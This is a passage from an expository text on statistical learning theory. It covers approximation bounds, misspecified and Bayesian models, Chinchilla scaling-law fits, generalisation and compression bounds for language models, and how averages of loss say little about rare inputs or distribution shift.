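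In yes-or-no decisions, the right answer jumps at a boundary, but the network's output is continuous, so it must also be wrong about some points. Cybenko proves that the volume of the misclassified region can be as small as desired, but notes that the theorem does not guarantee where that region lies. Even a tiny part of the cube could contain many of the inputs that people send.

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, supplied a rate. Let C measure how strongly the target function oscillates (the average size of its frequencies, weighted by their strength in its Fourier transform). On a ball of radius r, some network with m nodes has a mean squared error of at most

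(2rC)² / m.

If r is 1 and C is 10, then 40,000 nodes are enough for an error of 0.01, regardless of the number of inputs. Methods that combine m functions chosen in advance, such as polynomial terms, do much worse. With d inputs, their error over the same class of functions cannot shrink faster than (1/m)^(2/d), so with a hundred inputs, halving the error can take about 10^15 times as many terms.

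The catch is C. Barron warns that it is often exponentially large in the number of inputs, in which case the network needs exponentially many nodes after all. For a network fitted to n examples, Barron also gives a bound on the total error, proportional to

C²/m + (m d / n) ln n.

In Barron's bound, adding nodes to the network reduces the approximation error but raises the estimation error. The bound is smallest when the number of nodes grows roughly as the square root of the number of training examples. It leaves out optimisation error, because Barron knew of no algorithm that provably finds an accurate network in a reasonable time.

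### The nearest wrong model

If the model family does not contain the true distribution, more data cannot lead training to it. Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) shows that, under suitable conditions, the maximum likelihood estimate instead converges to the member of the family with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution.

Lecture notes from Stanford University explain that this follows from the identity between excess log loss and divergence in the first section, because the member with the lowest expected log loss is also the nearest to the truth. In a review of White's later book on the subject, the statistician Cosma Shalizi notes that consistency can fail even in this weakened sense for some forms of misspecification.

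The "nearest" predictor is nearest only on average. Suppose a population has two groups, one with 90% of the people and the other with 10%. An event happens to 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one. If every predictor in the family must give everyone the same probability, log loss is lowest at the overall rate, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

| Forecast | Loss in the larger group | Loss in the smaller group | Average loss |
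|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.82 for everyone | 0.350 | 1.563 | 0.471 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 (outside the family) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

If training starts at 0.5, every step towards 0.82 lowers the average loss but makes the smaller group's forecast worse. At the optimum, that forecast is wrong by 72 percentage points, and the group's loss has more than doubled. More data or a better optimiser would only bring the predictor closer to 0.82. This forecast is perfectly calibrated, like the daily 45% rain forecast in the first section, but it is wrong for both groups.

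Giving the two groups equal weight in the loss moves the optimum back to 0.5, which improves predictions for the smaller group but worsens them for the larger one. Predicting both well requires a family that can distinguish the groups, which would remove the approximation error of 0.146. A language model can distinguish far more kinds of case than this toy family can. But a finite model probably still has to treat some different cases alike, and doing so adds least to the average loss where the cases are rare.

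The choice of loss also matters more when the model family does not contain the true distribution, because different losses can then have their minimum at different members of the family, whereas every strictly proper loss has its minimum at the true distribution if the family contains it. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that log loss penalises near-zero probabilities so heavily that a few outliers can move the optimum a long way.

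### When averaging over models makes things worse

A Bayesian learner has the same problem. Jewson explains that, under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates around the same nearest member of the family. More data reduce the influence of a bad prior, but if the model is wrong, they generally narrow the posterior around the wrong answer. The posterior's stated uncertainty then no longer matches how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample.

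Those regularity conditions are stronger than the ones needed when the model is right, and ordinary problems can violate them. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give a simple example. Each data point starts with a fair coin toss. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is normal noise around zero. On tails, x and y are both exactly zero. The learner averages over polynomials of many degrees and assumes that the noise is the same at every x, which is false because half of the points have no noise.

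The best curve is the flat line y = 0, which belongs to the family and has substantial prior weight. Bayesian inference does very well without the tails points, but when they are included, the posterior moves to more and more complicated models as the sample grows, and the predictions of y become poor. In a related experiment with a fixed, large number of terms, the learner eventually recovered, but it needed far more data than it would have with a correct noise model.

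Points lying exactly on the right curve do harm because the forecast averages over many curves. Wiggly curves that all pass close to the origin agree there and disagree elsewhere, so their average forecast is confident at x = 0 and uncertain at other places. This matches how the noise really behaves, which no single member of the family can express. The average gets a lower log loss than the best single member by giving weight to bad curves.

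A low loss is not always a sign of general quality. Within the model family, the same curve is best for both log loss and squared error. Yet Grünwald and van Ommen found that the learner's unusually good log loss caused its bad squared error. They add that someone who cares only about log loss can use ordinary Bayesian inference without worry.

Their repair is to weaken the data's influence on the posterior, by raising the likelihood to a power η:

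posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the data don't change the posterior at all. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. For each candidate η, it goes through the observations in order and measures how well predictors drawn at random from the current posterior would predict the next observation. It scores the predictors individually instead of scoring their average, so mixing bad curves doesn't improve the score. In an experiment with 100 data points, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. When the model was correct, it did only slightly worse than the standard method.

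The evidence for this failure comes from simulations, and Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how often something similar happens with real data. Jewson lists several competing ways to choose the exponent and notes that a single exponent cannot in general correct the uncertainty about every parameter at once.

### A formula for the loss of language models

For language models, researchers try to estimate these errors from many training runs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers, the standard network design for text, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They fitted the final losses with

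L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Their values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. They measured the training loss, but they had more text than they used, so it served as an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text.

Hoffmann and colleagues derived the formula from a decomposition of risk much like the one in the first section. E is the loss of the Bayes-optimal predictor, which they call the entropy of natural text. A/N^a is the approximation error of the best transformer with N parameters. B/D^b combines the two remaining errors, the estimation error from having a finite sample and the optimisation error from stopping training after a single pass over it.

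Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure, reading the losses off the colours of the dots, and obtained rather different constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37). The original fit had an optimisation error, because Hoffmann's team had averaged the fitting errors over the data points instead of adding them up, and on that smaller scale the fitting program stopped too early. Rounding the published constants made the fit even worse.

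The table applies the unrounded constants to two models that took about the same amount of compute to train. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Model and constants | E | A/N^a | B/D^b | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, refitted | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
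| Chinchilla, refitted | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Chinchilla, original | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |

With the refitted constants, Gopher has a smaller approximation error than Chinchilla but a higher loss, because it was trained on too little text for its size. The two estimates of E, the loss floor, differ by 0.12, which is most of the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the refitted floor.

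### How literally to take the terms

Even a formula that fits the data well does not establish the irreducible loss. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to 117 training runs on program code. Hoffmann's formula gave an irreducible loss of about 0.2. The other fitted slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% against 1.03%, but gave an irreducible loss of zero. Taken literally, this would mean that a large enough model could predict every token of code with certainty, including names that programmers choose freely. That is hard to believe, so the formula probably stops being accurate somewhere far beyond the range of the data.

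The other terms are no easier to interpret. In Barron's bound, the estimation error increases with the size of the network, but B/D^b does not depend on model size. Hoffmann and colleagues justify this by saying that the speed of the optimisation method should not depend on the number of parameters. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) object that the formula lacks theoretical support, conflicts with results on some simple models, and often fits significantly worse than the alternatives. They prefer to fit a separate curve for each fixed model size or amount of data, so the floor and exponent depend on which value is fixed.

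The term A/N^a can also include optimisation error. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models with many settings, such as the size of the training steps. When they kept the best of 4 settings at each scale, no scaling law was visible. The law appeared with the best of 64, but was accurate only with the best of 256. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than large ones. In a carelessly tuned study, some of the apparent benefit of size could therefore come from larger models being easier to train.

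Fitting the curves also involves a flat valley like the one in the last section. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for constants that fit each set at least as well as those found by the standard procedure. They extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data. The curves' estimates of the computation needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Part of this spread comes from imperfect fitting, since the standard fits were 2% to 180% above the lowest possible fitting loss. But in artificial data, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of about 75.

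This means that E, A/N^a and B/D^b are better treated as a convenient summary of past runs than as measurements of the irreducible, approximation and estimation errors. The observation that loss falls smoothly as models and datasets grow still holds.

### Why developers stop early

The formula does explain why nobody trains a large model to its lowest possible loss. Training costs about 6ND arithmetic operations, so at a fixed cost, a model with 1% more parameters has to make do with about 1% fewer tokens. The change reduces A/N^a by a percent of itself and increases B/D^b by b percent of itself. At the best split these cancel:

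a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.

With the refitted constants, the two sides for Chinchilla are 0.028 and 0.028, so the split was almost ideal. With the original constants, they are 0.029 and 0.041, which implies that a smaller model trained on more text would have been better. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the original constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla on 20, which is consistent with the refit.

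The equation also implies that, with ideal planning, B/D^b stays at about 95% of A/N^a however large the budget is. Nearly half of the excess loss therefore comes from limited data and unfinished training. A developer who kept training the same model until B/D^b was close to zero would have got a lower loss by using the same computation to train a larger model. Halving the excess loss takes about 6.7 times as many tokens and 7.3 times as many parameters, or nearly 50 times the computation.

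In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a popular shortcut for estimating the split, which fits parabolas to the losses, is biased even on noise-free data. For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, they estimated the resulting waste at 6.5% of the training budget, or about $1.4 million.

Developers also have reasons other than cost for not fully minimising the training loss. Maier and colleagues describe how developers often add a penalty to the loss to favour simpler or more robust predictors. Even a predictor that exactly minimises this combined objective would usually not have the lowest training loss.

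Finally, companies often don't aim for the lowest loss for a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for that aim, and that developers train many small models on far more text because small models are cheap to run. According to Czech and colleagues, this is typical of small and medium-sized commercial models, while the largest are still often close to the 2022 recipe. On the refitted formula, a model with a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its training text would cost the same to train and about a tenth as much to run. Its predicted loss would be 2.03 instead of 1.97, which can be worth accepting for a product that answers millions of questions a day.

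## When does a low training loss carry over to new data?

Hoffmann's team could treat the training loss as an estimate of the loss on new text because they used almost every passage only once in training. Most training runs reuse the same examples many times. Training then favours whichever predictor happens to fit those examples, which creates a generalisation gap between the training loss and the loss on new data. A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on this gap.

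### Counting the candidates

Take a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, and a predictor that somebody fixed before seeing the data. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits the probability that n independent examples make it look much better than it is:

P(R − R_n > ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²),

where R is the population risk and R_n the training loss. Now let training choose among M predictors. The chosen one can be misleading only if at least one of the M is, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). So

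P(some predictor has R − R_n > ε) ≤ M e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the family satisfies

R ≤ R_n + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

With 10,000 examples, a million predictors and δ = 1%, the square root is 0.030. A predictor with a training error of 5% therefore has a population error of at most 8%, no matter how training selected it. The margin for a single predictor fixed in advance would be 0.015, so choosing among a million candidates only doubles the margin.

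A network with 1.65 million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, is one of about 2^(53 million) candidates. With 50,000 examples, the margin comes to 19, so the bound guarantees only that the error rate is below 1,900%. Theorists call a bound vacuous when it is no lower than the error rate of guessing.

### From counting predictors to counting labellings

Counting parameter settings overcounts, since many settings give the same answers. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the ways a family can label a sample. Their proof compares the training sample of n inputs with an imaginary second sample of the same size, so only the labels on those 2n inputs matter, and an infinite family can be handled like a finite one. A family with VC dimension d can label n inputs in at most (en/d)^d ways when n is at least d. Straight lines in a plane have d = 3, so they can split 10,000 points in fewer than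 a trillion ways, out of 2^10,000 conceivable ones. The margin shrinks roughly like √(d ln(n/d) / n).

If d is at least as large as the sample size n, all 2^n labellings are possible. The logarithm of that number is n ln 2, so n cancels in the finite-class formula and the margin is √(ln 2 / 2) ≈ 0.59 for every sample size. This is more than the 0.5 error rate expected from answering a yes-or-no question by coin flip, and the actual VC bound gives a larger margin.

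Large networks can have enough parameters to fit any labelling of their training data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) prove that a simple two-layer network with 2n + k parameters can fit any labelling of n examples with k input values each. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, this requires about 103,000 parameters, and the networks they tested had more than a million. But parameter count alone doesn't determine this capacity. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) cite Vapnik's example of the curves sin(ax), which have one parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

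None of this contradicts VC theory, which guarantees a small gap between training loss and loss on new data only for limited families of predictors. But large networks often have a small gap too, and the theory could not explain why.

### Networks that fit random labels

In 2016, Zhang and colleagues tested whether training reaches only a small, well-behaved subset of the functions a network can represent, as some researchers had hoped. They replaced the labels of the training images with random ones. The table shows their results for one network on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

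| Training labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| True, with two standard precautions against overfitting | 100% | 89.1% |
| True, without them | 100% | 85.8% |
| Random | 100% | 9.8% |

Training on random labels required no change to the optimiser's settings and took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, with more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels.

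The second and third rows have the same architecture, number of examples, training method and training error. A bound on test error that depends only on these must allow for an error of 90% in both cases. So a training error of zero doesn't by itself distinguish a good classifier from one that guesses. An explanation of the difference has to involve the labels or the particular parameters that training found.

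When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and accuracy on new images fell gradually as more labels were randomised. The networks had evidently learned the patterns that remained while memorising the random labels, so the experiment does not show that networks merely memorise real data.

### A limit to uniform convergence

Uniform convergence can fail even over the much smaller set of predictors that training returns when the labels are real. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter gave examples of this in 2019. In one, a network learns to tell which of two nested spheres in 1,000 dimensions a point lies on, and it does well on new points. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved every training point onto the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network got the moved points wrong, even though they look like any other random sample from the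 same distribution.

On the moved sample, this network's error was close to 100%, while its population error was close to zero. Any uniform bound for a set that contains such networks must be at least as large as that difference, so it is nearly vacuous. A low training error can carry over to new data even when uniform bounds cannot guarantee it.

### When fitting the noise does little harm

Classical textbooks describe a U-shaped curve, in which error on new data falls as the family of predictors grows, then rises as the predictor begins to fit noise. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported that error peaks around the size at which the family can just fit the training data perfectly, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. They found this "double descent" in neural networks, decision trees and other methods. Others later pointed out that similar curves had appeared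 decades before. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention a reanalysis that recovers the U-shaped curve for some of the simpler methods by measuring complexity differently, but it did not cover deep networks.

The usual explanation is that, at the peak, almost no function in the family passes through all the data, and any that does must swing wildly to reach the noisy points. A larger family contains many such functions, including smoother ones. Zhang and colleagues note that, for linear models, gradient descent always ends at a solution that fits the data and has small weights.

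Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out when a perfect fit to noisy data is harmless, a case they called benign overfitting. In their analysis of linear regression with very many input variables, the learned function is the sum of a simple part that predicts well and a spiky part that fits the noise but barely affects predictions elsewhere. The one-neighbour rule from the section on consistency also fits its data perfectly, but each wrong label spoils predictions throughout the neighbourhood around it.

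Benign overfitting also shows that a predictor can be accurate even when its training error is useless as an estimate of its error on new data. In the town with the rain forecaster, the best possible error rate is 15%. A predictor that fits every past morning has a training error of zero, so its generalisation gap is at least 15 points, however many mornings are on record. Its error rate on new mornings could still be close to 15%. The same can happen with squared error. Under log loss, a perfect fit requires certainty about every past morning, and a predictor that was also certain about new mornings would have infinite population risk.

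Many researchers conclude that training prefers simple functions and that simple functions generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that VC theory connects generalisation to the simplicity of a family of functions, and that they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function. Which functions count as simple also depends on the language used to describe them. So calling a preference for small weights "Occam's razor" does not explain why that preference works.

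### Charging for the length of the description

Compression bounds come closest to filling this gap. They begin with a small change to the union bound. Instead of giving each predictor an equal share of the allowed failure probability δ, give predictor h the share P(h)δ, where the weights P(h) add up to at most one. The same derivation yields

R(h) ≤ R_n(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

With M equal weights, this is the earlier bound. If a fixed code describes each predictor h in C(h) bits, and no description is the beginning of another, then the weights 2^(−C(h)) add up to at most one. With these weights, ln(1/P(h)) becomes C(h) ln 2. The margin then depends on the description length of the predictor that training found, and no longer on the size of the family.

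Suppose the labels of 50,000 images are set by coin flips, so that every predictor is right half the time on new images. The bound gives a 99% probability that no predictor with a 1,000-bit description gets more than about 58% of the sample right. There are too few short descriptions for any of them to match that many random labels by luck, and storing all the labels takes about 50,000 bits. If the labels are real and a predictor with a 1,000-bit description gets 95% of them right, the bound implies, with the same probability, that it will be right on at least 86% of new images.

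The code must be fixed before anyone looks at the data, since otherwise one could give the shortest description to whichever predictor training returned. The search for a predictor can be as elaborate as one likes.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a learner that draws its predictor at random from a distribution Q. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) For a loss between 0 and 1, the standard form, as given by Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, is

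average risk ≤ average training loss + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the first section. If Q is a single predictor, KL is just ln(1/P(h)). If many neighbouring parameter settings work equally well, Q can spread over all of them, and the charge is lower because nobody has to specify the parameters precisely. When Q covers evenly a region to which P gives a thousandth of its weight, KL is only 6.9, whatever the number of parameters. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this to obtain non-vacuous bounds for randomised networks with many more parameters than examples.

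Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, illustrate the trade-off with a search for a prompt that makes a language model recognise hate speech. P(h) was the probability that a language model gave to the prompt's wording. A long prompt, chosen for accuracy alone, had a training error of 8.7% and a test error of 14.1%. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a higher training error, 13.1%, but a lower test error, 11.2%. Its description length was 17 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), compared with 83 for the long prompt. Computed for the same number of examples, the bound was 47% for the short prompt and 95% for the long one. Both bounds are far above the test errors, and the difference in test error could be due to chance, but the bounds rank the two prompts in the same order as test error, while training error ranks them in the opposite order.

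Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a compression bound is tight only if some predictor with a short description fits the data. Whether such a predictor exists depends on the data, and the theorem does not guarantee it. The bound can still certify a given predictor, because anyone can compress the predictor and check how well it fits. But the bound does not explain why predictors with short descriptions fit real images and texts.

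### Bounds for language models

Language models pose three extra problems for generalization bounds. Log loss has no upper limit, neighbouring tokens are not independent, and the models have billions of parameters. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) addressed each problem in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They capped the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing (a 1% share caps it at about 22 bits per token), and they treated whole documents as the independent examples. They trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using only a few adjustable numbers to control all the changes to its weights.

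The resulting bound was 12.12 bits per token, lower than the 15.62 that uniform guessing scores. It was the first non-vacuous bound for a language model, but the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text and had a held-out loss of 10.53 bits. The same network trained normally had a held-out loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76, too high to be a useful guarantee.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents. They used Azuma's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that allows each observation to depend on earlier ones. Because the bound divides the model's description length by the number of tokens, here 1.2 trillion, the description can be very long. Rounding the weights of Meta's published LLaMA2 models to two bits each shortened it enough. The bounds were 4.28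 bits per token for the model with 7 billion parameters and 6.39 for the one with 70 billion, against 14.97 for guessing. The larger model predicts better but gets the worse bound, because its description is ten times as long, which multiplies the margin by about three.

The token-level bound covers less than its predecessor. It applies to the expected loss when the next token is redrawn after each context in the training data, but not to the loss on new contexts. Lotfi and Kuang's team reply that many different tokens could follow most contexts, so a model cannot do well by memorising the one that did. They also estimated this expected loss for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 98% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. That isn't strong evidence, since almost anything that improves with model size would correlate with accuracy across a few models of different sizes.

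### Why the gap should shrink with scale

If larger models get worse bounds, the theory seems to point the wrong way. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, answer that developers who follow the Chinchilla recipe increase the data along with the model, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The description length per training token is then roughly constant. With N parameters of b bits each and D tokens, it is

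C ≈ (N/D) × b × ln 2,

or about 0.1 nats at three bits. They also proved a new inequality that takes account of how much the loss varies from token to token. If it varies little, the average is more reliable, and the main term of the bound is proportional to C instead of √C. In their worked example, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the bound allows the following amounts above the training loss.

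| Term | Reason for the charge | Nats per token | As models grow, at a fixed number of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| C × ln(vocabulary size) | Length of the description | 1.22 | Constant |
| √(2C) | Capping the loss | 0.47 | Constant |
| Σ√C | Variation Σ of the loss between tokens | 0.03 | Falls |
| Quantisation gap | Loss added by rounding the weights | 0.10 | Falls |

The total is about 1.8 nats, added to a training loss of about 2. Guessing would give a loss of 11. The example assumes Σ = 0.1, but in Pythia, a family of openly published models, measured Σ fell towards 0.27 as model size increased. The third term should therefore be nearer 0.1, which changes the total little.

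At a fixed number of bits, only the two small terms shrink. The argument that the gap vanishes also requires large models to contain less information per parameter. One way to estimate that information is to imagine sending the training text to someone who has an identical untrained model. Both sides train on each passage after it arrives, so sending a passage takes as many bits as the model's loss on it at that moment. At the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained model. The estimate of the information in the model is the total number of bits sent minus the number needed to send the text using the finished model. On a graph of the loss during training, this is the area between the curve and its final level.

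This area grows more slowly than the data because the loss curve flattens. If the loss follows Hoffmann's formula with the refitted constants, the information per token is about 0.6 times the data term B/D^b. For Chinchilla, that is about 0.04 nats, a third of what four bits per parameter would imply. With a hundred times more data, the information per token would fall by more than a factor of five.

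The result is somewhat weaker than the word "provably" in the title suggests. The subtraction assumes that the finished model gives the shortest possible encoding of the text, which nobody has shown, so the result is an estimate and not a proven limit. For the Pythia models, it also gives worse bounds than counting bits, and the extrapolated curves cross only at 20 to 30 billion parameters. The argument takes the shape of the loss curve as given, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain why the information content is low. It does show that a smoothly flattening loss would be hard to reconcile with a large generalisation gap.

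Generalization bounds now exist for reinforcement learning too. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, such as mathematics and programming. They first trained a teacher model without restrictions, then a student model whose changes to the base model had a very short description. Only these changes count towards the bound, because the base model existed beforehand. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, and the guaranteed accuracy was within 6% to 11% of the student's measured accuracy. This reasoning holds only if the base model's developers had not already trained it on the same questions, which is hard to rule out for public mathematics problems.

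### Whose risk does the bound limit?

Most of these guarantees apply to a compressed version of the model, but people use the original. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that nobody controls how the two are related, so a tight bound for the compressed model may be uninformative about the original.

One reply is to compress less. Two-bit LLaMA2 models write good text, and people do run them in that form. Bazinet and colleagues have a more general answer. The original can be wrong where the compressed model is right only if the two disagree, so

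error of the original ≤ error of the compressed model + rate of disagreement.

Estimating the last term requires only new, unlabeled inputs. For a handwritten-digit classifier with a test error of 0.5%, the resulting bound was 3.5%. For a CIFAR10 network with a test error of 5.8%, the bound was 35%, because the compressed model was much worse than the original and often disagreed with it.

Than and Phan bound the original directly. They divide the space of images into 200 regions and add to the training error a margin that depends on how the training images are spread over them. For 30 ImageNet networks with test errors of 12% to 30%, they report bounds of 30% to 46% with their best choice of regions. But the margin is the same 26.5 points for most of these networks, because the formula uses nothing about the network except its training error. The random-label experiment shows that the formula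 cannot be right in general. Zhang's network had a training error of 4.8% on randomly labeled ImageNet images, so the formula would give a bound of about 31%, but the error on new images with random labels is 99.9%. The theorem as stated has no condition that excludes such a network, so it is either wrong or missing an assumption.

Someone who only wants to know how good a network is would be better off testing it on held-out examples. With 10,000 of them, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.5 percentage points at 99% confidence for a network of any size. The tightest certificates that Bazinet and colleagues found use a similar method. One trains a second network on a random part of the data, tests it on the rest, and adds the disagreement between the two networks. Compression bounds are instead useful for explaining why training loss carries over to new data at all.

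### The same distribution and the same loss

Held-out tests and generalisation bounds both concern the average loss on new examples from the same source as the training data. Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds fail when the predictor is used on tasks from a different distribution, unless someone collects labelled examples from that distribution. Even within the training distribution, a predictor can have a low average loss and still make large errors on a rare kind of input.

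The guarantee also covers only the loss it is stated for. Lotfi and Kuang's team found that the chat versions of LLaMA2 have worse bounds than the base models. Meta had fine-tuned the chat versions for conversation, which made them worse at predicting ordinary text, and the bound measures only that prediction, not the quality of their replies. Finzi and colleagues suggest that bounding the quality of the text a model generates may be more relevant than bounding its log loss on text people wrote.

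## What does a low average loss say about rare or unfamiliar inputs?

Suppose a developer has kept every source of error small, so the predictor's population risk is only a small amount e above the Bayes-optimal risk. This low average excess risk limits how often the predictor can be badly wrong, but the limit is loose for rare inputs and may not hold at all if the inputs in use differ from those in training.

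### From an average to a single input

Write excess(x) for the predictor's expected excess log loss on input x. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the first section, so it is never negative. Inputs with an excess of d or more contribute at least d times their share to the average, which gives

e ≥ d × P(excess(x) ≥ d), and therefore P(excess(x) ≥ d) ≤ e/d.

By Markov's inequality, if the average excess loss e is 0.01 nats, at most 1% of inputs can have an excess of 1 nat or more, and at most 0.2% can have an excess of 5 nats or more. The average alone doesn't imply a tighter bound, because a predictor with an excess of d on a share e/d of inputs and no excess on the rest has an average excess of exactly e.

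The same reasoning applies to any group of inputs. If a group makes up a share m of the population, its average excess is at most e/m. By Pinsker's inequality, e must be at most 0.02m to guarantee that forecasts for the group are typically within ten percentage points of the truth. For a group that makes up a thousandth of all inputs, that limit is 0.00002 nats. The refitted formula for language models puts Chinchilla about 0.16 nats per token above the floor, nearly 8,000 times that limit. Chinchilla may still predict many rare kinds of text well, but we can't conclude that from its average loss.

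### Late trains and live cables

A hypothetical assistant answers yes-or-no questions by giving a probability of "yes". Of every thousand questions, 999 are routine, such as whether a train will be late, and one concerns a hazard, such as whether a cable is live. The true probability of "yes" is 50% for every question.

| Predictor | Says for trains | Says for cables | Excess on trains | Excess on cables | Average excess |
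|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 0.0204 | 0 | 0.0204 |
| B | 50% | 0.1% | 0 | 2.76 | 0.0028 |

B has about a seventh of A's excess loss, so a developer who chooses by loss will choose B. People who trust A will expect somewhat more late trains than there are. People who trust B will touch live cables, because it gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of being live to a group of cables when half of them are live. In a million questions, B gives this estimate for about 1,000 cables, of which roughly 500 are live.

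Log loss penalizes B's confident mistakes, but the penalty applies to only one question in a thousand. B's average loss would reach A's only if B put the chance that a cable is live at about one in two quintillion.

A held-out test may not help either. A random sample of 1,000 questions has a 37% chance of containing no cable, in which case B would get the best possible score. A test of only cable questions would expose B almost immediately. A developer could also give such questions more weight in training, but both remedies require someone to think of cables beforehand.

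Part of the problem is that excess risk measures the distance from the best possible predictor. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) objects that theoretical results of this form cannot distinguish merely suboptimal performance from catastrophe. It proposes comparing the outcome of deploying a system with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. Without the assistant, most people would presumably have tested the cable first, so B leaves them worse off than having no assistant, even though it is closer to the optimum than A.

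### When the mix of inputs changes

Now let P be the distribution of inputs in training and Q the distribution in use, and suppose that the true probabilities for each input are the same in both. If no input is more than K times as common in use as in training, then

excess risk in use = Σ Q(x) excess(x) ≤ K × Σ P(x) excess(x) = K e.

Suppose an electrical firm adopts the assistant, and one question in ten is now about a cable. Cable questions are 100 times as common as before, so K is 100 and the bound on B's excess risk is 0.276. B's excess risk equals this bound because all its errors are on cable questions. A's falls slightly, to 0.018. A becomes the better predictor once cable questions make up more than about 0.7% of the total.

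For text, K can be very large even when the shift looks small. If each word of a 100-word message is up to 10% more common in use than in training, and the words occur independently, the whole message can be 1.1^100, or about 14,000, times as common.

This density-ratio bound also assumes that the right answers stay the same, which they may not. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained in one setting will do well in another. For yes-or-no decisions, their bound is

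error in use ≤ error in the training setting + D + λ.

Two predictors from the family may disagree at different rates in the two settings. D is the largest difference between those rates for any pair in the family. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates across the two settings that any single predictor in the family can achieve.

To prove the bound, let h be the trained predictor and h* the one that achieves λ. In use, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in use is at most D higher than in training, and in training they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound.

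With enough unlabelled inputs from both settings, a developer can estimate D for a suitably limited family. Estimating λ requires right answers from the new setting, which developers usually lack. For example, suppose a second town, by the sea, has cloudy skies on half of its mornings, like the rain forecaster's town, but rain follows only 20% of the cloudy mornings and 90% of the clear ones. The skies have the same distribution in both towns, so D is zero. The best rule from the first town, "rain if cloudy", is wrong on 15% of days there and 85% by the sea. Every rule's error rates in the two towns add up to 100%, so λ is 1 and the bound allows any error rate. Discovering this requires rain records from the second town as well as observations of its sky.

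A richer family can reduce λ, since it may contain a predictor that is accurate on both the training inputs and the inputs in use, but it also tends to increase D. A family that contains every function includes two that agree on every training input and disagree on every other input. If the inputs in use never occur in training, D is 1 and the bound is again vacuous.

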